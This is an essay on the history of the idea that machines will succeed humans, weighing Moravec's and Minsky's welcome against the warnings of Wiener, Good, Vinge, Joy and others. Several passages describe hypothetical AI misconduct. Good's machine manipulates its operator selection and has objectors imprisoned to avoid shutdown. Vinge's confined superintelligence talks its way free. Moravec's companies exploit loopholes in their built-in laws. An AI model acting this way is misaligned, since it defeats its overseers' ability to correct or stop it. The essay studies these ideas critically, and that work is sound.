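# Machine Successors: Why Some AI Pioneers Welcomed Them and AI Risk Thinkers Came to Fear Them

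## What does it mean for machines to succeed humans, and who first raised the idea?

Machine succession is the replacement of humans by machines as the beings that direct the future, whether or not any humans survive. Writers have discussed it since the 1860s, and since the 1980s it has divided people who take artificial intelligence (AI) seriously. Some researchers welcomed it. They expected machines to outgrow their makers as children outgrow their parents, and saw little reason to regret that. The AI risk writers, a loose group who began publishing around 2000, expected much the same technology but concluded that it could destroy humanity or ruin its future.

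Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the idea of machine successors. The *Mail & Guardian*, a South African newspaper, described him "casually observing" that robots will eventually succeed us and that "humans clearly face extinction". In *Mind Children* (1988), as reproduced on the website organism.earth, he pictured the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" but said this was not oblivion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, also expected machines to improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, treats that event as a possible catastrophe, and the institute they wrote it for exists to make it less likely.

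Moravec, born in 1948, and Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), both saw intelligent machines as our children. Yudkowsky, born in 1979, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher born in 1973, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. He wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the danger from AI.

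### Four things that "succession" can mean

Machines can succeed humans by taking over their work. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots to make human labour pointless and proposed a pension in response. Governments would tax the automated companies and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. "We will retire the entire human race", he told Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. Under this plan only people would ever have the vote, so humans would lose their jobs but keep at least formal authority.

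Machines can also take over decisions without a revolt. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes a 1966 argument by a writer named Cade. A nation that builds a machine with superhuman judgement will want to use it for national policy. If officials limit its information, its advice gets worse. If they lift the limits, they have in effect surrendered the country to it. Other nations must then do the same or live under the domination of those that already have. Machines succeed humans in this story even if people remain healthy and numerous, because people no longer decide anything important.

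Humans might instead become machines themselves. The usual proposal is uploading, which means copying the working of a human brain into a computer so that the person continues there. The idea has followers now. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, relays a guest's account of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host congratulated those present, all AI workers, on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. Whether a person survives uploading is a question in the philosophy of personal identity. Humans would succeed themselves if the upload is the same person, but if it is a copy that only remembers being that person, the human has died and a machine has replaced them.

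Finally, succession can mean that humans die out. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots destroy nearly the whole human race, made this the popular version, but extinction and rule by machines are separate events. Machines could govern a thriving human population forever, or humans could disappear peacefully because everyone had chosen to upload their minds. Moravec's remark about extinction sounds less brutal given that he expected people to have that choice, although having it wouldn't help those who declined.

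### Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good

Muehlhauser's timeline begins with Samuel Butler, an English writer who was farming sheep in New Zealand in 1863. On 13 June of that year *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler applied Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machines, and wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors." He argued that machines change from one generation to the next, as when the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century led to the pocket watch. People keep and copy the designs that are useful to them, and he thought this did for machines what natural selection does for animals. He also wrote that people were adding self-regulating power to machines every day, and that this power would one day be to machines what intellect is to humans.

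Butler described these successors with admiration. They would know no jealousy, avarice or guilt, and humans would look up to them as the height of wisdom. He assumed that superior machines would have superior characters. Bostrom would later deny this with his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Butler thought humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and that the machines would treat us well because they needed us to feed them, mend them and above all build more of them. This argument holds only while machines cannot reproduce without help. Butler saw this, and remarked that the machines' days of "flirtation, courtship, and matrimony" seemed very remote.

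But in the last lines of the letter, Butler demanded "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. He added that if anyone called this impossible, that showed our servitude had begun. Much of the letter is a joke, so we can't safely take either the admiration or the call to arms as his settled opinion. Still, the welcome and the alarm both appear in this founding text, a few paragraphs apart.

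Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, took up Butler's idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his listeners to *Erewhon* (1872), the satirical novel in which Butler had reworked his letter. In another warning from 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing treated losing control and losing our rank as separate problems. Even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought, we should "as a species, feel greatly humbled".

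Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, doubted that people could rely on an off switch. His 1960 paper in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, started from programs that already existed. A checkers program that learned from its own past games could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. The programmer no longer fully controlled it and could not say in advance what it would do. Such machines also worked faster than people could follow. Their makers could in principle understand and correct them, but might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished. "We may not know, until too late, when to turn it off," Wiener wrote.

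Wiener's examples involved machines that did harm without malice. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles could win on points while the nation was destroyed, if the rules of the game did not match what the nation really wanted. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. He also thought the problem would get worse as machines improved, because owners want a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, and these qualities conflict. A clever Greek slave, for example, could end up controlling his duller Roman master. Wiener wrote that this progress brought the "catastrophe foreseen by Butler" nearer. He put no date on it, and he expected the brain to stay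 ahead of machines at some level of reasoning for a long time.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, supplied the mechanism that both later camps adopted. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The modern word is superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Good's argument has three steps:

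1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes humans at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it can design a better machine than any human could.
3. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so on.

Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in machine intelligence as machines design better machines. "Unquestionably" is too strong. His steps show that the first such machine could have a better successor, but not that each gain would be as large as the last or as quick to make, and an explosion requires something of that kind. John von Neumann, another pioneer of computing, had come close to the idea in a 1949 lecture that Muehlhauser quotes. He proposed a critical level of complexity below which automata can only build simpler automata, and above which each can build one more complex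 than itself. He too left open how fast this would happen.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This means relying on a dangerous machine for instructions on controlling it. Elsewhere he took the problem of control more seriously. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, he wrote in 1959 that the explosion would end either in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he was considering the problem of switching the machine off. A machine that wanted to stay on, he wrote, could recommend its own operators and suggest paying them well. It could choose older men who had no fear for their jobs, and replace them with robots later. It could have anyone who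 objected ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motives, as they do with politicians.

In the same 1970 paper Good, who worried concretely about machines with the wrong motives, also asked what a world without people would be worth. If machines took over, humans died out and machines could not be conscious, only a complex and pointless "zombie world" would remain. He gave that world a value of zero and ranked it above the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he judged their value to be negative.

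Wiener's warning came 28 years before *Mind Children* and Good's condition 23 years before it, so the dates do not fit a story in which a hopeful generation of pioneers gave way to a fearful one. Moravec wrote in that book that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he argued for building them anyway, because a growing machine culture could survive plagues and asteroids that would wipe out a human one. Muehlhauser went looking for early worries, so his timeline cannot show how common they were among people working on computers. It does show that anyone who welcomed machine successors in the 1980s had published objections to answer.

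### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist, presented *The Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993) forecast that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended." He then asked whether events could be guided "so that we may survive". He used "the Singularity" to mean the point after which our old models of the world stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without it, but 2030 is still ahead. Good's earlier forecast, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, was less accurate.

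Vinge based much of his forecast on the growth of computer hardware, citing Moravec's *Mind Children* for the trend. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. But he allowed that single neurons might do far more computing than people supposed. In that case, the machines of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power, and the Singularity might never come.

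Vinge thought that if superhuman machines were possible, they would be built. Automation brings such economic and military advantages, he argued, that a ban only ensures somebody else builds them first. He was no more hopeful about controlling them. He wrote that I. J. Good had captured the runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not think confinement would work either. A person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly could, over what felt like years, surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also expected competition to undermine rules built into the machine's mind, since rules strict enough to be effective would make it less capable than rivals without them.

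Vinge's essay relies heavily on this last argument but gives it very little support. He assumed that making a machine safer makes it less able, and that people would always choose ability. A machine whose goals matched its makers' would need no restraints, so it might be safe without being less able. AI risk writers later made this possibility, which they called alignment, the centre of their work.

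Vinge thought a world of superhuman minds could be "pretty bad" for humans. Physical extinction was possible, and perhaps not the scariest outcome. Superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of human ability and might keep them as components, some of them only to process signals. The best outcome he could imagine was that "humans themselves would become their own successors", so he urged research on intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability through networks, better interfaces and eventually direct links to the brain. He had hoped to find that this approach was clearly safer, but admitted that he had not. Amplified humans would keep instincts that evolved in deadly competition, and a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder.

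Vinge was unsure whether even success would be good. A mind that lives for thousands of years must keep growing or it will repeat itself like a tape loop, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, for the person it used to be. In some ways the new era matched our happiest dreams, and in others it looked a lot like his worst case. He did not choose between these views, and called the new era "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

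## What did Hans Moravec forecast, and why did he welcome it?

Hans Moravec forecast that an affordable computer would match the power of the human brain in the 2020s, and that by about 2040 robots would do every job better than people. He welcomed this because he thought of the robots as humanity's children. He based the dates on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which he kept revising for thirty years.

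### The brain in instructions per second

Moravec began trying to work out how much computing power human-level intelligence would need because his own computer was too slow. As a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, he was trying to make a machine see in three dimensions, which the laboratory's mainframe could not do in real time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that this led him to disagree with his adviser John McCarthy, the founder of the Stanford AI laboratory. McCarthy held that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only theory. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought it lacked computing power.

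Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measured the shortfall in MIPS, or millions of computer instructions per second. He used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, as a sample of the brain. Scientists understand it better than most nervous tissue, and robot vision programs already did a similar job, so he could compare the two:

1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. It does this about ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
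2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked this figure in two ways. The first used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one, so at chess Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction. If the estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so this check does little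 to confirm it. The second check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers tend to have about one megabyte for each MIPS, so the two figures agree, but the single byte was also a guess.

Scaling up from the retina is the weakest step, because it assumes that every part of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does. The estimate also allows only about 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec conceded is probably too few to simulate a real one. His figure was for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. A machine with that much computing power could match human abilities and still be unable to copy a particular person's brain cell by cell, so uploading might need far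 more power than he estimated.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power also changed over the years. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) put the brain at ten thousand times the retina, or 10 million MIPS. Four years later he had raised the ratio tenfold, which brought the estimate to 100 million MIPS. *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American in 2008, compared weights instead of sizes. The 1,500-gram brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of image-processing circuitry in the retina, and Moravec rounded the result up to 100 million MIPS again. The method is therefore accurate to an order of magnitude at best. This matters less for his forecast, because when computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error moves the date by only five years.

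Moravec argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain". The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and could manage a few million MIPS. He expected their successors to pass the brain's 100 million MIPS within a decade, but saw no reason to tie up such a machine doing what millions of people could already do. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. From this trend, he concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

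That date depends heavily on the growth rate. Moravec put the power available to AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS. The target was 200,000 times higher, or nearly 18 doublings away. Computers would reach it in 2016 if their power doubled every year, in 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2033 if it doubled every two years.

McCarthy might have objected that fast hardware does not write its own programs. Moravec argued that progress in AI had always followed the hardware. By his account, researchers worked with machines of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because budgets shrank as computers got cheaper. When computing power began to rise, performance rose too. At 1 MIPS a vision program could track a white line, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He also expected machines to learn most of what they needed from examples, and pointed out that a factory could train one program and copy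 the result into every robot it sold. This history fits his view that weak computers had held the field back, but it doesn't show that strong ones would be enough. Moravec accepted in Scientific American that he could be wrong. If he was, he wrote, people would one day find a human or animal skill that robots could not manage even with enough computing power to match the whole brain, but he saw no evidence of such a skill.

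### Four generations of robots

In his 1994 talk, Moravec expected robots to reach human level in four generations of about ten years each. He modelled the generations on the evolution of animals because he thought seeing and moving were harder to engineer than reasoning. Chess computers already played at grandmaster level, yet no robot could pick up the pieces on a real board as well as an average person. He thought this was because our ancestors had spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at perception and movement, and perhaps less than a hundred thousand on abstract thought. Writers on AI now call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

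The table sets the power he thought each generation needed in 1994 beside his figures in Scientific American fourteen years later.

| Generation | Dates given in 1994 | Power, 1994 (MIPS) | Power, 2008 (MIPS) | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 20,000 | Reptile | Moves around and handles objects in places built for people |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Small mammal | Learns from success and failure |
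| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Monkey | Rehearses actions in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Human | Reasons and plans |

Moravec used a kitchen robot to explain how the generations differ. If a first-generation robot can't finish a step because the worktop is cramped, the owner has to rearrange the kitchen, find other software or give up. A second-generation robot makes several false starts and then probably finds its own solution. A third-generation robot tries the step many times in simulation before touching anything, and can learn a task by watching someone do it. A fourth-generation robot that hears the bath running can predict that it will overflow and turn off the tap.

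Fourth-generation robots would also accept much broader instructions. Moravec's examples were "earn a living", "make more robots" and "make a smarter robot". The last could lead to the intelligence explosion Good described. Moravec expected these robots to design their own successors, after which the world would "become ever stranger".

In a 1995 *Wired* interview, Moravec gave the same sequence and said that by about 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. He kept that date in 2008, although he had raised his estimates of the computing power required at every stage. The first generation of robots, which he had forecast for 2010, did not arrive on time.

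### Taxes, built-in laws and police

Moravec expected people who lost their jobs to robots to make a living for a while by amusing one another, but he argued that this couldn't last. Farm and factory workers spend part of their wages on services, and the people who provide those services spend the money on food and goods. Robots would not buy services, so money would build up with the companies and their owners. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford. The pension from birth that he proposed, paid out of taxes on the robot companies, was meant to return the money to the public. He told Blair that he saw no answer other than redistribution, despite his "free-market reflexes". Poor countries could do the same by taxing any robot company that settled there, with international rules to protect countries too weak to insist on the tax.

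The pension depends on the companies continuing to pay it, even when they have no human staff and are cleverer than any government. Moravec thought making sure they paid would be voters' main task for the next century. Taxes would be the companies' biggest expense and human customers their main source of income, so a company that stopped pleasing people would go broke. If a company broke the law, the state could fine it, restrict it or close it down, using force bought from other companies if necessary.

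Moravec put more trust in controlling the companies' goals. In his design, a powerful reasoning system makes the plans, while much simpler modules decide which outcomes are desirable. Lawmakers would write the law into those modules. He had in mind an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people, perhaps extended to all of corporate law. A company built this way would have "no desire to cheat". Moravec had few qualms about keeping such minds in bondage because, he argued, engineers can build robots to enjoy the role, whereas enslaving humans takes force and indoctrination.

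Moravec thought accident or human malice might still produce a rogue company with "superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals". He proposed "police" clauses in every company's core laws that would make the others act together against it, by refusing to deal with it or by force. Anti-trust clauses would make any company that grew too large split into competitors.

These measures address the cases Moravec described, but they share a weakness. He expected the companies to find "creative interpretations" of their laws, and allowed for a period of tuning to correct them. People would then have to notice and close, in time, loopholes found by minds far quicker than theirs. The police clauses would help if one company went wrong alone, but if the mistake were in the laws that all the companies carried, the police would have it too.

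Moravec wanted limits on people as well. He thought a biological human, who is not bound by corporate law, could become very dangerous after conversion into a robot that can keep extending itself. He described freely growing superintelligence as "too dangerous for Earth", and would let people on Earth improve their health, strength and intelligence only within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their pension, vote, police protection and right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a home in space.

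His forecast for space undermines this arrangement. High taxes on large and dangerous plants would push companies to move their research off the planet. Some parent firms on Earth would then fail, leaving their space divisions without owners, customers or taxes. Moravec called these divisions and the converted humans "Exes". The divisions would start with the built-in laws, but the laws would matter less as the divisions redesigned themselves without human voters to direct them. Competition would be fierce, and other Exes would probably eat one that fell behind and use its materials. Moravec added that the same might routinely happen to "humans who dally too long on slow Earth".

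In the *Wired* interview he admitted that the arrangement was unstable, and said that the robot industry in space would eventually come back for the Earth. He said that drawing up the robots' laws would be humanity's most important work. The laws could delay that return, but he did not expect them to hold forever. He dated the comfortable retirement to around 2050 and the Exes to 2100 and beyond.

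### Why he was not alarmed

Moravec believed that the machines would be children of our minds because they would "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values", as quoted in The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article on his book *Robot*. He thought these shared values could outlast the built-in laws. In the 1994 talk he argued that former humans would probably stay decent, because nobody would choose to become a psychopath. Superintelligent minds could also remember how billions of others had behaved, so honest ones would find it easier to trade than cheats. But he also expected natural selection to prevail in space, where the principles that guide the Exes would slowly evolve and the most effective would spread. A good reputation protects those who have something to trade, and humans on Earth would have little that the Exes needed.

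He also thought that having descendants is different from dying out, because he saw evolution as the accumulation of information. If information is what counts, the family line continues when machines take over from bodies. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) described human DNA as about a billion carefully chosen bits, produced by three billion years of trial and error that had recently created nervous systems able to learn. He called learning a faster kind of evolution. Passages of *Mind Children* on organism.earth describe how human culture then sped up the flow of information again, notably with movable type. His 1978 paper *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* had already called intelligent machines the final step in a revolution in the nature of life.

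Moravec's comparison of the machines to children leaves out most of what makes succession acceptable to parents. Parents die of old age whether or not they have children, and their children do not usually push them aside. Moravec's machines could push aside people who would otherwise have gone on living, or whose own children would have. According to The Futurist, he thought humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or as pets. A parent might take comfort in being outlived, but a person absorbed by the machines for staying too long on Earth gets nothing from having had descendants.

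Moravec's answer to those people was that the machines might recreate them. He imagined that the machines in the inner solar system would eventually turn all the matter around them into computers, and that this region of computers would spread outward. In an excerpt from his next book, which Blair printed with his interview, Moravec wrote that the region could memorise everything of interest that it consumed, including whole biospheres. Their inhabitants might carry on as simulations without noticing any change, and be safer than before because they belonged to such powerful patrons. In *Mind Children* he went further and suggested that future computers might resurrect everyone who had ever lived. They would work out the past by running the laws of physics backwards from the present, and he thought "it might be fun" for them to do it.

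Roger Penrose, the Oxford mathematical physicist, called the resurrection idea a "total misconception" when he reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He wrote that nobody could measure the present state of the world accurately enough to work backwards from it, and that no increase in computer power would make the calculation possible. His objection does not apply to the other proposal, because a machine that takes apart a living person could record them directly. But that person's survival depends on whether the machines find them interesting, and on whether an exact copy of a person is the same person. Moravec treated the second point as settled, though many philosophers do not.

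Moravec argued for building the machines whatever the danger, because they could survive plagues and asteroid strikes that would destroy a human civilisation. This is a good argument for spreading into space, but it does not show that machines should replace people. In his own plan, robots would tame asteroids that threatened the Earth while humans lived off their pensions, which would protect people without replacing them. The argument favours succession only if the survival of some intelligent culture matters much more than who takes part in it. It also leaves out the danger from the machines themselves, which Moravec expected to return one day to claim the planet.

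Moravec's remaining argument was that nobody could stop the succession. Robots would be cheaper and better than workers, competition would force companies to use them, and past predictions that computer progress was about to end had all failed. He told Blair that the trick was "to handle this retirement gracefully". Even if he was right, something unavoidable can still be terrible, so his argument is a reason to prepare for succession but not to welcome it. It is also hard to reconcile with his safeguards. He thought governments could keep superintelligent companies paying taxes for decades and ban robotic enhancement over the whole Earth. Governments with that much power might also be able to slow the research down.

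### Penrose, Weizenbaum and Joy

Penrose mainly complained that Moravec's *Mind Children* did not make clear where established science ended and speculation began. Much of his review was about Moravec's assumption that a mind is a computation. In the book, Moravec described how this would make uploading possible. A robot surgeon simulates one layer of your brain at a time and lets you press a button to switch between the simulation and the original tissue. When you can't feel any difference, it removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. Once the skull is empty, the old body dies and you wake up in a new one. Penrose found this "horrific". He argued that people often fail to notice losing a small part of the cortex, and that as more of the brain was removed, less of the patient would remain to notice anything. Consciousness could therefore fade out completely while the simulation still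 produced reports that all was well.

He set out three positions on the question:

- The brain is a computer, and any system that runs the right computation is conscious. This was Moravec's view.
- A computer could in principle simulate a brain and control a robot exactly as a person would, but it would not be conscious. Penrose associated this view with the philosopher John Searle.
- Conscious thought depends on physical processes that no present kind of computer can simulate, so computers will never have genuine understanding. Penrose argued for this view himself.

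If Penrose was right, computers would stay tools and there would be no succession to welcome. If Searle was right, machines could still outperform us and take over, leaving "insentient robots" to rule the planet, as in Good's zombie world. Calling the machines our children would then be a mistake, because no conscious being would inherit anything. Penrose complained that Moravec had not even mentioned Searle's argument.

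In *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"*, Moravec (1999) answered Searle's "Chinese Room", a thought experiment about a person who holds a conversation in Chinese by following written rules without understanding any of it. Moravec called the argument absurd. He estimated that a person working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He was right that nobody should trust their intuitions about a process on that scale. But his estimate does not show that the room would understand, only that it is much harder to picture than Searle made it seem.

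Moravec told Blair that a robot that serves people needs a model of how they feel, and can apply the same model to itself. It would then describe its own behaviour as loving or afraid, which Moravec thought came very close to human consciousness. In the 1998 paper he added that the engineers who knew a machine's workings best would be the last to admit that it had a mind, just as nobody sees intelligence in a brain under a microscope. Both points explain why people would come to treat such robots as conscious. Under Searle's view, people would do so even if the robots felt nothing, so Moravec's evidence does not show which of the two is right.

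He kept arguing with Penrose for years, in *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (Moravec, 1992) and in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (Moravec, 1995), a review of Penrose's next book on the subject. By 2008 he was writing that there was "room for brilliant people to disagree", but he still insisted that all the evidence pointed to a brain that runs on physical laws a computer can simulate.

Penrose also doubted that humans could safely hand over to evolving machines, and this argument does not depend on consciousness. In discussing computer viruses in *Mind Children*, Moravec calmly anticipated a world of information systems beyond human control. Penrose wrote that biological evolution had had billions of years of practice, and he found it almost inconceivable that anyone could ever trust a new version of it running inside computers.

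Joseph Weizenbaum thought it was a waste of time to argue about whether the machines would work. He was an MIT computer scientist who had escaped from Nazi Germany as a boy and later wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. He said that *Mind Children* aimed at a "final solution to the question of humanity", and explained the remark some years later to Pörksen, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. He objected to the claim that a human being is nothing more than an information-processing machine, though he did not think Moravec was a Nazi. The Nazis had portrayed Jews as vermin before murdering them, and he feared that people who thought of humans as machines would find the end of humanity easier to bear. Superior robots might be many generations away, he said, but this image of human beings was already spreading with the authority of science behind it.

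Pörksen replied that people have long compared the heart to a pump without losing respect for one another. Weizenbaum agreed that science needs such comparisons and objected only to the claim that they are the whole truth. His attack on Moravec's attitude to people is less convincing. He said Moravec despised the body, but Moravec admired human sight and movement more than human reasoning, and his retirement plan was meant to keep everyone alive in comfort. Weizenbaum's criticism of the last stage of the forecast is stronger, because Moravec did describe the disappearance of biological humans as something to look forward to. Moravec could only do so because he thought nothing essential about them would be lost.

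Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, accepted much more of the forecast. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, his April 2000 essay in *Wired*, he quoted a passage of *Robot* in which Moravec says that species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought that taxes and other government coercion could prevent this, perhaps for a long time. Joy saw no reason to rely on that. He also doubted that people who moved into machines would still be themselves, and thought that robots would not be our children in any sense.

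Joy concluded that humanity should give up the most dangerous technologies and, if necessary, stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections to verify this and a code of conduct for scientists like the Hippocratic oath. Vinge had already argued that such bans only ensure that somebody else builds the machines first. Both Moravec's and Joy's plans depended on governments doing something extremely difficult. Moravec needed them to pass laws that would bind minds cleverer than any legislator, and Joy needed them to stop every company and army in the world from building such minds.

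## Did Marvin Minsky welcome machine successors or warn against them?

Marvin Minsky did both, and the dates of his statements do not show him giving up one view for the other. In 1984 he warned that a tiny design mistake could lead a powerful machine to put its own goals ahead of ours. In 1994 he wrote that robots would inherit the Earth and be our children. In 2000 he described how a machine working on a mathematical problem might take the solar system apart.

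### Robots as our children

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an essay for Scientific American, Minsky (1994) began with ageing. He wrote that the average human lifespan had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but that hardly anyone seemed to live past 115. He attributed this limit to natural selection, which favours genes that help people have and raise children but does little for people who have finished doing so. Even if doctors cured every disease, he argued, bodies would still wear out, because cells make too many kinds of random chemical mistakes for any simple repair system to correct. He therefore expected people to replace organs as they failed, and he saw hearts as pumps and muscles as motors.

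The brain is different, because a person who received someone else's brain would lose the knowledge that made them who they were. Minsky wanted to extend the brain first and replace it later. He suspected that it was reaching its limits. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed many memory experiments and found none in which people learned and retained more than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, someone who learned for 12 hours a day would collect about three billion bits in 100 years, few enough to fit on one compact disc. Minsky imagined connecting new devices through millions of tiny electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain, and then adding more devices until people had replaced every part of the brain and body.

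He relied on nanotechnology for the last step, which means building materials and machines atom by atom. A million machines that each assembled a thousand parts a second could put together a trillion parts in minutes. At that speed, assembling the brain's synapses, which Minsky put at about a hundred trillion, would take a little over a day. He argued that brains could not work if they depended on every small detail, so a replacement need only reproduce the important effects that each part has on the others. It could then run a million times faster than the original, and half a minute would seem as long as a year. His argument shows that a copy could leave out some details but not which ones, so a builder who guessed wrong might produce a working mind that was no longer the same person.

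Minsky accepted that people who did this would be "making ourselves into machines", and asked whether machines would then have replaced us. He saw little sense in thinking in terms of "us" and "them", and preferred Moravec's idea of future machines as our own "mind-children". He ended by answering the question in his title: "Yes, but they will be our children." He wrote that we owe our minds to every creature that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that our job is to make sure their struggle does not end in "meaningless waste".

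This answer suits a person who gradually changes into a machine. But Minsky also used "mind-children" for new minds that people would build, which need not start out as ignorant as human babies. He asked what they should know, how many of them to make and who should decide their attributes, but he didn't answer. A mind that somebody else designed is not a later stage of you, so the distinction between "us" and "them" returns.

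Minsky tried his ideas on several audiences, and in informal polls at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether living for 500 years would be boring. Minsky worried that people so resigned to death might be dangerous, since they had little to lose. Most of them would presumably have turned down a new brain, so his future would contain both people with new brains and far slower people without them.

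Minsky was blunter in conversation. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (Horgan, 2026) republished Horgan's account of a day he spent with Minsky at MIT in May 1993. Minsky told him that humans might be approaching their mental limits but would soon create machines that could surpass them as scientists. Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science. "You're a racist, in other words," Minsky replied, and Horgan looked for signs of irony but found none. Minsky also called humans "dressed up chimpanzees" and said that what mattered was to grow. A former associate had warned Horgan about such remarks and advised him not to use one unless Minsky said it three times. Minsky's spoken remarks do call for that kind of caution, but the essay he published in 1994 made much the same case in calmer language, so his welcome was more than an attempt to shock a journalist.

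### The three risks of 1984

Minsky had been much less relaxed ten years earlier, when he wrote about a novella by Vernor Vinge. Minsky (1984), in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, predicted the end of programming as people then knew it. They would express what they wanted through gestures and examples, and huge programs that understood their intentions would write the code. Many programmers now work in much this way. Minsky thought people would be glad of the change, because users care about what a program does and not about how it works. He also thought that it carried three serious risks:

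1. People would stop understanding how machines carried out their wishes. The more freedom they gave a machine to choose the means, the more accidents they would risk, and they might notice a mistake only when it was too late to turn back.
2. People would deceive themselves about what they wanted. They like to think that they have clear wishes and only struggle to express them, but Minsky argued that the wishes themselves are muddled.
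3. People would build programs that pursue goals and keep making themselves more powerful. With machines like that, the "slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

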